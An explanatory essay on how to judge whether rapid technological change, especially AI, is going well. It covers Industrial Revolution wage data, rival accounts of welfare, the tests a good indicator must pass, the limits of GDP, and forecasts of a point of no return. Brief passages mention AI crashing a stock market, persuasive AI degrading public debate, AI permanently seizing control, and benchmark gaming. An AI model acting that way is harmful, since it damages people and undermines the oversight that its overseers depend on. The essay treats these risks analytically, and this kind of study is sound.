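# Measuring Whether Rapid Technological Change Is Going Well: GDP, Global Temperature and the Proposed Alternatives

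## What would it mean for rapid technological change to go well?

New technologies change how people work, how long they live, who holds power and what dangers they face. Measuring whether such change is going well means using regularly collected evidence to judge whether it is leaving people and societies better off. The subject draws on economics, statistics, moral philosophy and the study of catastrophic risk, and it has no agreed measure. The two numbers people most often use to describe the state of the world are GDP (gross domestic product, the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period) and the planet's average temperature. Neither was designed to judge a technology such as artificial intelligence, which could raise output, cure diseases and spread new weapons within the same few years.

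In statistics, an indicator is a quantity that people measure regularly because they think it shows the state of something harder to observe, as body temperature shows infection. A proxy is a measurable substitute for what one cares about, and it is useful only while the two move together. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for learning until schools start teaching to the exam. A dashboard presents several indicators side by side. A composite index combines them into a single number using weights, so whoever chooses the weights decides how much a year of schooling counts relative to a year of life. A leading indicator moves before the change one wants to know about, as orders for machinery tend to fall before a recession. A lagging indicator moves only after the change, as unemployment often peaks once a recession is over.

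AI is advancing very fast in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. In a November 2026 update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR estimates that capabilities at the developer Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research; *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards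 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

### Four questions inside one

"Is it going well?" combines the separate questions of how fast technology is changing, how well people live, how a society shares the gains and the power, and which futures remain open and at what risk. METR's task lengths are relevant only to speed, since they could double every few months in either a golden age or a disaster.

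Speed still matters, because human thought and institutional schedules do not accelerate with technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his answer to Khrushchev. If thought and institutions also ran ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. Since they would not, the better comparison is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would face decisions that are hard to reverse, with less time to understand each one.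 They do not argue that the faster pace would be worse overall.

A country could also grow richer and distribute the money evenly while one company or ruler gained control over everything that mattered. And a population could live well and share its wealth fairly but still face a rising risk of catastrophe that income data would not show.

### Britain between 1780 and 1840

The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of fast technological change that did not quickly raise most people's incomes. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers amid growing output, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named the episode after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, which is adjusted for changes in prices, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, the real wage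 grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow.

In Allen's explanation, the new machines, and the cities and railways that went with them, raised the demand for capital, and employers could not easily substitute extra workers for it. The owners of capital therefore took a larger share of national income, from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. They saved and invested part of the extra profit. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages began to rise along with productivity. The pause in wages disappeared when Allen ran the model without the period's population growth, and the rise in inequality disappeared when he ran it without faster productivity growth.

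There are competing estimates for nearly every number in this account. The 12% relies on the wage index from Feinstein (1998), *Pessimism Perpetuated*, which found that an average working-class family's living standards rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated a far larger rise in wages. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) also found a far larger rise, using payments to workers hired by the year instead of the usual day wages. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) collected the estimates and recalculated Allen's output figure.

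| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, recalculated by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, with the cost-of-living index that Allen prefers | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

By Clark's figure, wages did not lag behind output. Allen replies that Clark's price index is in some respects worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's series contains a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage series, but he disagrees with Allen about who gained. Measuring how well workers lived and measuring labour's share of national income require different price indexes. The first divides wages by the prices of what workers bought, and the second divides the same wages by the prices of what the country produced. British exports such as cotton cloth were getting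 rapidly cheaper, so the two calculations give different results. Using the second, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to about 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Profits did take a growing share, but at the expense of landowners. It seems fair to conclude that wages trailed output in the early decades, but by less than the famous pair of numbers suggests, and that a large shift of income from workers to capitalists is in doubt.

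The average omits the losses of particular groups and changes in working time. The power loom destroyed the craft of hand-loom weavers, and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) calls the collapse in their wages incontrovertible, whatever happened to other workers. Humphries and Weisdorf infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so part of the growth in annual income was payment for extra days of work.

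### Rival accounts of success

Whether those longer hours count as a loss depends on one's view of a good life. Many economists would say that things go well when people get more of what they want, and that their choices show what they want. Humphries and Weisdorf cite the historian Jan de Vries, who argued that families worked more because they wanted to buy new goods that had come on the market. If so, the longer year was a gain by their own standards. If a family worked more because the law pressed it to, or because it had more mouths to feed, the same hours are harder to count as a gain. The usual objection to judging by preferences is that people adapt their wants to what they can get, so a person with no prospects may report few unmet wishes.

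Others would judge the change by how people feel. Surveys can track happiness directly, without assuming that shoppers know what is good for them. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining a machine that gives its users any pleasant experience they want. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel from inside.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, proposed looking at capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education and taking part in public life. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person who is fasting has the option to eat. By this standard, a technology succeeds when it gives people a wider range of lives to choose from, whichever they choose. The difficulty is deciding which capabilities to include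 and how to weigh them against each other.

People who put rights and self-government first would not accept any of these totals as sufficient. They would count a change as a failure if it left citizens rich and content but unable to remove their rulers or refuse automated decisions about them. To measure success, they would examine laws, courts and elections, and who can use them in practice.

Much of the work on advanced AI starts from the more basic aim that humanity should survive it. MacAskill thinks this aim is too modest. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he treats the value of the future as the product of two factors, "Surviving" and "Flourishing". Surviving is the chance of avoiding any near-term event that locks in a future of almost no value. Such events include extinction and permanent rule by an AI whose own existence is worth nothing. Flourishing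 is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the future after that has 10% of the value of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future after survival as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. MacAskill therefore concludes that the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. On this calculation, flourishing is the larger problem whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the value assigned to the future after survival, so the conclusion depends heavily on that value. Someone who thinks that almost any free and prosperous civilisation would be close to the best possible might put it at 90%. With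 the same 80% chance of surviving, the risk to survival would then be the larger problem, by more than two to one.

MacAskill cautions that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. It also concerns only the long-term future and leaves aside plainer reasons for preventing disasters, such as not wanting one's family to die. Finally, it isn't clear that anyone can do much about flourishing, and he writes that if the argument fails, it will be for this reason.

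### Steering without a destination

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes aiming for an intermediate stage, called viatopia, at which society is already heading towards a "near-best" future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a specific ideal end state, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopians have repeatedly been confident and wrong about the ideal, while protopianism offers no way to choose when many large problems arrive together, for example between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to make it safer.

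MacAskill bases the contents of viatopia on an analogy with John Rawls's primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, among them material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions for steering: many futures remain possible, people reflect on their values, and better arguments tend to win. He considers the list provisional. It is practical for measuring progress because a government can estimate the risk of war, for example, without first deciding what ultimately matters. The steering conditions are much harder to observe, and it is not obvious how to measure whether better arguments are winning.

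*What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues, 2022) is more concrete, though it says little about the world that would result. It sketches six ways in which the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, probably much faster) might go well. In two of them, alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, proves easy or succeeds by luck. In the others, companies and regulators build many overlapping safeguards, an accident provokes strict regulation, the United States and China cooperate, or a state-led project gets far enough ahead to take its time.

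The accident scenario is the most instructive for measurement because every measure of living standards would be falling as the long-term outlook improved. An AI system at a finance firm crashes the stock market, and the recession eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs and causes humanitarian crises in poor countries. Governments then restrict advanced AI, which gives researchers time to make it safe. Hobbhahn and colleagues count this as a success and rate it somewhat unlikely, but more likely than the scenarios with easy alignment or overlapping safeguards.

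Readers of the essay found gaps in it. One asked what happens if the first well-aligned systems belong to bad actors, or to good actors who don't know what to do next, and the essay's writers agreed that this was a fair criticism. Another asked how stable any of these successes would be. The reply compared the most realistic outcome to a more extreme version of the situation with nuclear weapons today, where norms and rules mostly hold but a small disturbance could still wreck everything.

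### Whose idea of success?

Asking whose goals an AI system should be aligned to leads to asking whose goals define success. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, have put that question to their own field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the word "desirable" brings in a particular outlook. Few people would call it an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, but Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's scheme counts this as one, in the same category as nuclear extinction.

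Cremer and Kemp trace the outlook to three beliefs: that posthuman lives could be far better than present ones, that morality requires maximising total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from the very rich. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of what would be lost, and to involve the public in the judgement through deliberation.

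One reply is that the practical conclusions require much less than those three beliefs. A person who thinks only that the future could hold more value than the present, and that people today have some duty to protect it, will also want to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp grant that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, but deny that those theories lead to the same priorities. A second reply is that popularity does not make a moral view correct. Cremer and Kemp concede this too, but argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is right. MacAskill's viatopia answers only part of the objection. It leaves the destination open, but "near-best" still assumes a scale on which futures can be ranked, and a community that values a simple life might not accept that every society should want technological capability.

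Better data would settle some of this. Surveys can find out what people hope for from the distant future, just as archives can show what a farm servant earned in 1810. But no survey can establish whose welfare ought to count. If a country grows richer and eats more meat from factory farms, whether that decade went well depends on whether the animals' welfare counts. The same is true of people not yet born, and of digital minds if any turn out to have experiences. Engels' pause raises the same problem among humans. If Allen is right, the profits that held wages back in 1820 paid for the capital that raised them in 1880. Even with no dispute about the wage data, people could still disagree about whether it was fair for one generation to earn less so that their grandchildren could earn more.

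### Tests for an indicator

Within any one account of success, some indicators are much better than others. A good indicator must first be valid, meaning that it changes with the thing it stands for. As the British example shows, day wages are a poor guide to living standards when the number of days worked has doubled. AI time horizons may have a similar problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could complete in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. Models may well have improved on tasks with checkable answers as fast as METR reports, yet still be much less useful in an office than that progress suggests.

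An indicator should also be timely enough for people to act on it. When a technology changes every few months, a measurement that arrives a generation later is of little use. During the Industrial Revolution, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the growth in productivity, and historians did not publish annual estimates of output for the period until 2015.

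A measure is comparable if a given difference means the same thing across years and places. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but ten more points on an AI benchmark may be a small improvement or a huge one. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" depend on a scale that does not exist.

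The indicator should also be attributable, meaning that people can tell what caused it to move. Some historians blame the stagnant wages of the early nineteenth century on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on grain, while Allen blames the economics of the new machines. Crafts adds that population was growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 in the older economy. Compared with that, the actual rise of 12% since 1770 was a good result. People cannot tell from a wage series alone whether technology helped or harmed workers, because that depends on what would have happened without the technology.

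Last, an indicator should be hard to game. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and this problem is unusually large with AI. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which works best on problems where a computer can check the answer, and those are also the easiest to turn into a test. Keeping the test questions secret makes cheating harder, but outsiders then have to take the score on trust.

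## What does GDP measure, and why can it mislead when technology changes fast?

GDP is prompt and fairly comparable across countries, because statistical offices publish it every quarter under rules that most countries share. Its weak point is validity. GDP measures production, mostly production for sale, and a country's production can rise or fall without a matching change in how well its people live, especially when new technology keeps changing what there is to buy.

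### What GDP counts, and what it was for

GDP includes only final goods and services, since adding up every sale would count the same work several times. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $4, GDP rises by $4. Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up what households consume, firms invest and governments buy, then adding exports and subtracting imports. They value most things at the price the buyer paid. A free public school has no price, so they use what it costs to run.

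GDP grew out of work done during the Great Depression, when the US Senate asked the Commerce Department to estimate the country's income. The economist Simon Kuznets supervised the resulting report, *National Income, 1929-32* (Kuznets, 1934). He added up goods and services at their market value and subtracted whatever the economy had used up in making them, including the wear on machines. He left out housework because it belonged to family life and nobody had a reliable way to price it, though he wrote that its value across 30 million families must be "imposing". He saw that this omission distorted his figures, because families were doing more for themselves as the market economy contracted. He also excluded burglary and bootlegging, because he took a society's laws to show what it regards as harmful.

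Kuznets warned in the report's most famous sentence that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income, because nobody can judge welfare without knowing how people share the income, and because the figure leaves out how hard and unpleasant the work was. In a less famous passage shortly before it, he wrote that income per head, corrected for prices, sheds light on changes in welfare, and that comparing it between countries or years gives "valuable indications". He objected to people reading the number too literally, such as by taking a 30% fall in national income to mean a 30% fall in welfare, or assuming that a country with twice the income is twice as well off.

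By 1937 Kuznets wanted to subtract items that did people no good, starting with armaments. Econlib's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why this view lost. Under the prewar definitions, the economy appeared to shrink whenever output for consumers fell, even if weapons factories were expanding. In 1941 a new federal agency recommended more government spending for the following year and was refused for this reason. Wartime planners needed a total that covered everything the country could produce, and the concept that became GDP provided it.

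Kuznets accepted gross totals for planning but not for judging success. In *Problems of Interpretation* (Kuznets, 1946), he argued that these totals, which include some of what production uses up, measure activity. Only net income measures how well the economy meets people's wants, which he took to be its purpose. He asked whether a commuter's bus fare was consumption or a cost of earning a living, but warned that pushing the question too far would leave nothing to count as consumption. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* observes that governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number.

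### When growth in GDP does track welfare

To compare one year with another, statisticians have to combine changes in the quantities of very different things, such as bread and haircuts. Real GDP growth does this by weighting each good by its share of spending. Leaving aside saving, government and foreign trade, the formula is:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1, σ₁ is that good's share of all spending, and the shares add up to one. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to real growth. Statisticians update the shares as people's spending changes.

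*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), by Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, sets out when this formula works. Everyone must have the same preferences, and those preferences must be homothetic, meaning that spending shares do not change with income. A person with ten times the income then buys ten times as much of everything. Baskets of goods can then be ranked by a function U for which U(kx) = kU(x), where x is a basket and k is any positive number. A higher U always means a better basket, but doubling U does not mean doubling anyone's happiness, because U only ranks baskets.

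Under these conditions, GDP growth equals the growth of U. Shoppers buy each good up to the point where its price is proportional to its marginal utility, the extra U from one more unit. A good's share of spending therefore equals its marginal utility times its quantity, divided by the sum of that product over all goods. By Euler's theorem, that sum equals U whenever U(kx) = kU(x). The growth rate of U is therefore the sum, over all goods, of each good's share of spending times the growth rate of its quantity.

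Suppose U is the square root of food times clothing, which leads everyone to spend half their money on each. If food grows by 4% and clothing by 2%, real GDP and U both grow by 3%. Which one grew first doesn't matter, because U depends only on what people have now.

### Faults that better statistics could repair

Most familiar complaints about GDP are compatible with this logic. Trammell classes them as "merely measurement issues" because, if everyone had the same homothetic preferences, good enough data would resolve them.

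Free products are the best-known case. GDP includes Facebook's advertising revenue, as a reader pointed out after City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) stated that GDP does not count products like Facebook. But GDP leaves out the consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A project called GDP-B estimates this surplus by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up the product. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would fully solve the usual problem of new goods.

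GDP also leaves out home production. It falls if a man marries his maid and she keeps doing the same work without wages. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura have worked on an expanded measure that would include what households make for themselves. Statisticians could similarly count improvements in health, leisure or even the weather by asking what people would pay for them.

GDP also has two technical faults. First, prices and quantities change continuously, but statisticians record them only every quarter or year, so they must choose whether to weight goods by their old spending shares or their new ones. The choice matters most for goods whose prices collapse within months. Second, when large buyers use their bargaining power to pay less for a good than it is worth to them, GDP gives that good too little weight.

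### Food and string quartets

Trammell identifies a "deep issue" that would remain even with perfect data. Preferences differ from person to person and are not homothetic, so the share of a budget spent on each good changes with income. Elon Musk, for example, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. As a result, the formula no longer gives the growth of any utility function U, and its result can fall while everyone's life improves.

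Trammell and the Stanford economist Chad Jones show this with two goods in *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026). In Trammell's version, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once concerts are common, their number grows by 1% a year, and people have the same amount of food as they would have had without music. Satisfaction from each good has a ceiling, because a person can enjoy only so many apples in a day. A quantity c of either good gives satisfaction u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where ū is the ceiling, c̄ is a constant that makes u(0) equal zero, and θ is greater than 1.

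As food becomes plentiful, another meal loses value quickly. The supply of concerts grows slowly, so another concert keeps more of its value. Food therefore becomes cheap relative to music, and people spend a rising share of their money on music. The speed of the shift depends on θ, which governs how fast people tire of having more. If θ is 2 and both goods are already plentiful, the ratio of spending on quartets to spending on food rises by about 4% a year:

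| Years since spending on the two was equal | Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.0% |
| 35 | 80% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8% |
| 55 | 90% | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% |
| 115 | 99% | 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.04% |

Growth keeps falling towards 1%. Real GDP roughly triples over the first 55 years, whereas an economy with only food would have grown about fifteenfold. The people with quartets eat just as well and also have music, so they are better off every year, yet their measured growth is far lower.

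Trammell and Jones get the same outcome when workers have to choose between farming and performing. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease: spending moves towards goods whose productivity grows slowly. In Trammell and Jones's view, a world with infinitely more GDP is still not a better one, so it does not help to reply, as defenders sometimes do, that GDP was only ever a measure of production.

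Now suppose that people forget how to play quartets. They have plenty of food and nothing else, and they live exactly as they would if nobody had ever invented the quartet. Yet real GDP is lower than it would have been without quartets, because it grew more slowly while the music lasted and fell when the concerts ended. If this happened after the 55 years in the table, an economy that started that period at the same level but never had quartets would now have at least five times the real GDP.

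This is called path dependence, because the figure depends on the path an economy took as well as on where it ended up. According to Trammell, specialists in index numbers have long understood the problem, but too many other economists have forgotten it. Path dependence also affects measures that contain real consumption or real GDP, including productivity statistics and the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income with health and schooling.

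### Right about countries, unreliable about futures

Despite these problems, Trammell agrees that GDP is useful in practice. A person about to land in a random country should almost always hope for one with a high GDP, and the same holds for a random year within a decade or a random century of one country's history. His August 2026 essay is about a comparison people rarely make, between technology paths, which are different possible sequences of inventions and improvements. He argues that if a phone call from 2046 revealed which of two random futures had come about, people should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

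He illustrates this with an artificial world in which food grows at 5% a year, string quartets at 5/2%, haircuts at 5/3%, and so on. The possible futures differ only in how many of these goods people invent. Because spending drifts towards the slowest-growing good, an economy with n goods ends up growing at 5/n% a year. That is 5% with food alone, 1% with five goods and 0.5% with ten. Each invention makes people better off but lowers growth, so across the possible futures GDP and prosperity move in opposite directions.

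An economist living in that world would still find the familiar correlations between GDP and living standards. Countries with higher GDP could afford more of whatever goods existed. If the output of everything fell by a tenth in one year, GDP and living standards would fall together, and over the centuries both would rise.

Trammell concedes that the output of many later inventions does not grow more slowly than that of earlier ones. Semiconductor output, for example, grows far faster than that of live music. But he suggests two reasons why more variety could still mean slower growth. If the number of researchers is fixed, more goods means fewer researchers working on each, so each good improves more slowly. And where producers learn by doing, the makers of a new and expensive good get little practice because they sell few units.

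### Constant growth while more and more becomes free

Another of Trammell's models drops the assumption that the output of new goods grows slowly. The output of every good eventually becomes infinite in this model, but GDP growth never changes.

In a hypothetical economy, a good that will become free in i years costs i per unit today, so its price falls steadily to zero. Consuming a quantity x of any good gives 1 − e^(−x) of satisfaction, which can never exceed 1. Everyone has a fixed budget of ¼, with which they buy only goods that are less than a year from becoming free. They buy each good until the extra satisfaction per unit, e^(−x), equals the good's price, i, so they buy −ln(i) units.

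| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth in quantity, per year | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.386 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.921 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.184 | 2,171% | 400% |

As a good nears the date when it becomes free, the quantity people buy grows explosively, but their spending on it shrinks at just the rate that cancels the effect. Once it is free, it has no weight in GDP. Real GDP therefore grows by 400% a year forever. The 400% comes from the simple numbers in the model, and only the fact that the rate stays constant matters. Meanwhile, each year adds another batch of goods that people can have in unlimited quantity.

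Books already work a little like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but nobody counts that as explosive economic growth, because readers now spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest economies has been nearly constant for so long.

### Growth after full automation

Forecasts about advanced AI often use GDP growth to measure how much AI will change the world. The simplest argument for explosive growth is strong. If robots can make everything, including more robots, the economy grows at a rate equal to the saving rate times the number of robots one robot can build in a year. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he treats that as a lower bound on how fast the best machines could multiply. If machines automate everything, his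 natural central case is a growth rate one to ten million times today's.

He is very unsure of it, because nobody knows how people that rich would divide their spending between more of the old goods and new ones. He sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he gives even odds that peak growth will be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, with a quarter of the probability on either side of that range. The chance that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate is then ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔, or one half.

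Even in some of these cases of slow GDP growth, the output of everything people make today could have exploded. A government could also restore explosive GDP growth by forbidding people to work or to rent out beaches and artefacts. This would make everyone worse off, but it would move spending back to goods that machines can make in ever larger quantities.

These odds are one economist's guesses, and Trammell says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. His broader claim, that GDP and prosperity are weakly correlated across technology paths, is also a guess, because showing it would require a probability for each path, and he does not attempt that. His examples prove that the link can break completely, but not how often it will.

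### What GDP leaves out by design

GDP also, by definition, leaves out how income is distributed. It would be the same whether one family received all the income or everyone received an equal share, which is why British output per worker could rise for decades while wages lagged behind. Kuznets also noticed that wealthy people pay more for personal services, so the same services add more to national income in a country with a rich upper class than in a more equal one.

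GDP also does not subtract what production uses up. If a country cuts down its forests and sells the timber, GDP includes the sale but not the loss of the forests. Net domestic product, which gets far less attention, subtracts the wear on buildings and machines, as Kuznets did in 1934, but it does not subtract the loss of forests.

Harm can add to GDP when people are paid to deal with it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, makes no adjustment for property that a catastrophe destroys. It estimated that Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017 destroyed $121.0 billion of private buildings and equipment and $10.4 billion of the government's, with no direct effect on GDP. Net product leaves out such losses too, because the official allowance for wear covers only normal damage. Production tends to drop at first, as BEA's *How and when will the economic effects of Hurricane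 Katrina be reflected* explains, but construction may pick up later, and the rebuilding counts as output. By the same rule, if AI made fraud and cyberattacks more common, the fees of the firms that repaired the damage would also count as output.

### The case for GDP

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts many of these gaps but thinks critics make far too much of them. *GDP Is Good, Actually* (Lincicome, 2026) reports that across countries, life expectancy, schooling, leisure and reported life satisfaction, among other things, rise with real GDP per person, while infant mortality falls. Alternative measures such as the Human Development Index rank countries much as GDP per person does. The pattern also appears within countries. European regions with higher GDP per person had longer life expectancy between 2008 and 2019, and richer American metropolitan areas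 had more plentiful jobs and fewer single-parent households.

GDP tracks the Human Development Index partly because income is one of the index's components, and partly because richer societies can afford better hospitals, cleaner water and more years of education. GDP also has practical advantages over most measures of welfare. Countries calculate it in a standard way, and the BEA publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends.

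*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compares GDP per person with an index of well-being that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. The two are highly correlated, so GDP ranks countries roughly correctly, but the gaps between the two measures are often large. France's GDP per person in 2007 was 67% of the American figure, and its consumption was only 60%, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*. Including leisure, inequality and mortality brings Western Europe much closer to the United States. Many African and Latin American countries fall further behind, because lives there are shorter and incomes less equal.

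Growth over time shows a similar gap. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* reports that the Jones and Klenow index grew by about 3% a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2%. Lincicome counts such findings in GDP's favour because they suggest that it mainly errs by understating progress. His most dramatic example is the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of a single calculation fell by a factor of 73 trillion between 1850 and 2006, a scale of decline that standard price indexes miss.

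Two MIT researchers, in a study described by City Journal, used AI to read millions of product listings in Sears mail-order catalogues and separate price rises that reflected better quality from inflation. In 1922, for example, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress, and by 1928 it bought an ornate silk one. By existing price indexes, American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 2.6% a year. Corrected for quality, it grew 39-fold, or about 4.2% a year. Trammell and Jones reach a similar conclusion using what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Their estimates suggest that American welfare has risen more than fivefold since 1940, though the result is very sensitive to the interest rate they assume.

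### Do the correlations answer Trammell?

These correlations cannot refute Trammell, however many are collected, because each compares places or periods on the one path that technology actually took. His world of ever slower goods would produce the same correlations. The regional evidence has the same limit, because people in rich and poor American cities can buy the same phones and medicines. Comparing the cities shows only that having more money to spend on those goods is better.

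The causal argument about hospitals and clean water supports using GDP for many decisions. When a government decides on a tariff or an immigration rule, the goods that exist in the world stay much the same, so a policy that raises GDP will usually let people have more of what they want. Lincicome has these policies in mind. Trammell's objection applies to choices that change what people invent, such as how quickly to automate research or which technologies to fund first.

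Knowing that GDP mostly errs on the low side doesn't help much in ranking two futures, because the error would have to be about the same size in both. The Sears figures suggest that its size varies, since the correction is especially large for the years before the Second World War. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017) that the gap between measured and actual progress is widening, because statisticians designed GDP for a "wheat-and-steel economy" and innovation itself makes the mismeasurement worse. If he is right, the futures with the most new goods would also have the largest errors, and correcting for them could reverse the official ranking.

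A better defence would be that the most valuable inventions also speed up the production of older goods, as electricity did. Prosperity and measured growth would then tend to rise together across technology paths. That may be true of AI, and Trammell himself finds the argument for explosive growth powerful. But nobody has estimated how strong this tendency is, so a decade of 2% growth could mean that AI had changed very little or that it had made most of today's goods nearly free.

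## Would economic statistics show the change in time?

Publishing GDP figures promptly doesn't help if output is one of the last things a new technology changes. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that growth might speed up only after people had lost the chance to influence how AI turns out. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will transform society, and "takeoff speed" is how quickly AI goes from useful to transformative.

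### The point of no return

Forecasters often defined "transformative AI" and "slow takeoff" by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, called AI transformative if using it wherever it was profitable would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Some people reasoned that transformative AI had to be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth.

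According to Kokotajlo, people who worry about AI use such forecasts to estimate how long they have left to influence it. They therefore need to predict the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome. It might be the day a dangerous system finishes training, or it might come years earlier. More probably, it would be a long period in which human influence declines.

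He argues that faster growth is an effect of AI capabilities, since he doubts that anything else will speed up the world economy within twenty years, and that it will come some time after them. Extrapolating GDP to forecast AI is therefore like extrapolating global temperature to forecast fossil fuel use. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, perhaps different ones, and would follow them after its own delay. Either event could come first, and anyone who expects them to coincide needs to explain why.

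He thinks the point of no return will probably come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A political faction, however, could get decisive help from a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. In a cold war, the great powers might keep their best AI off the market. Persuasive AI might also damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on how to govern AI. By his count, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could push world growth well above its normal rate.

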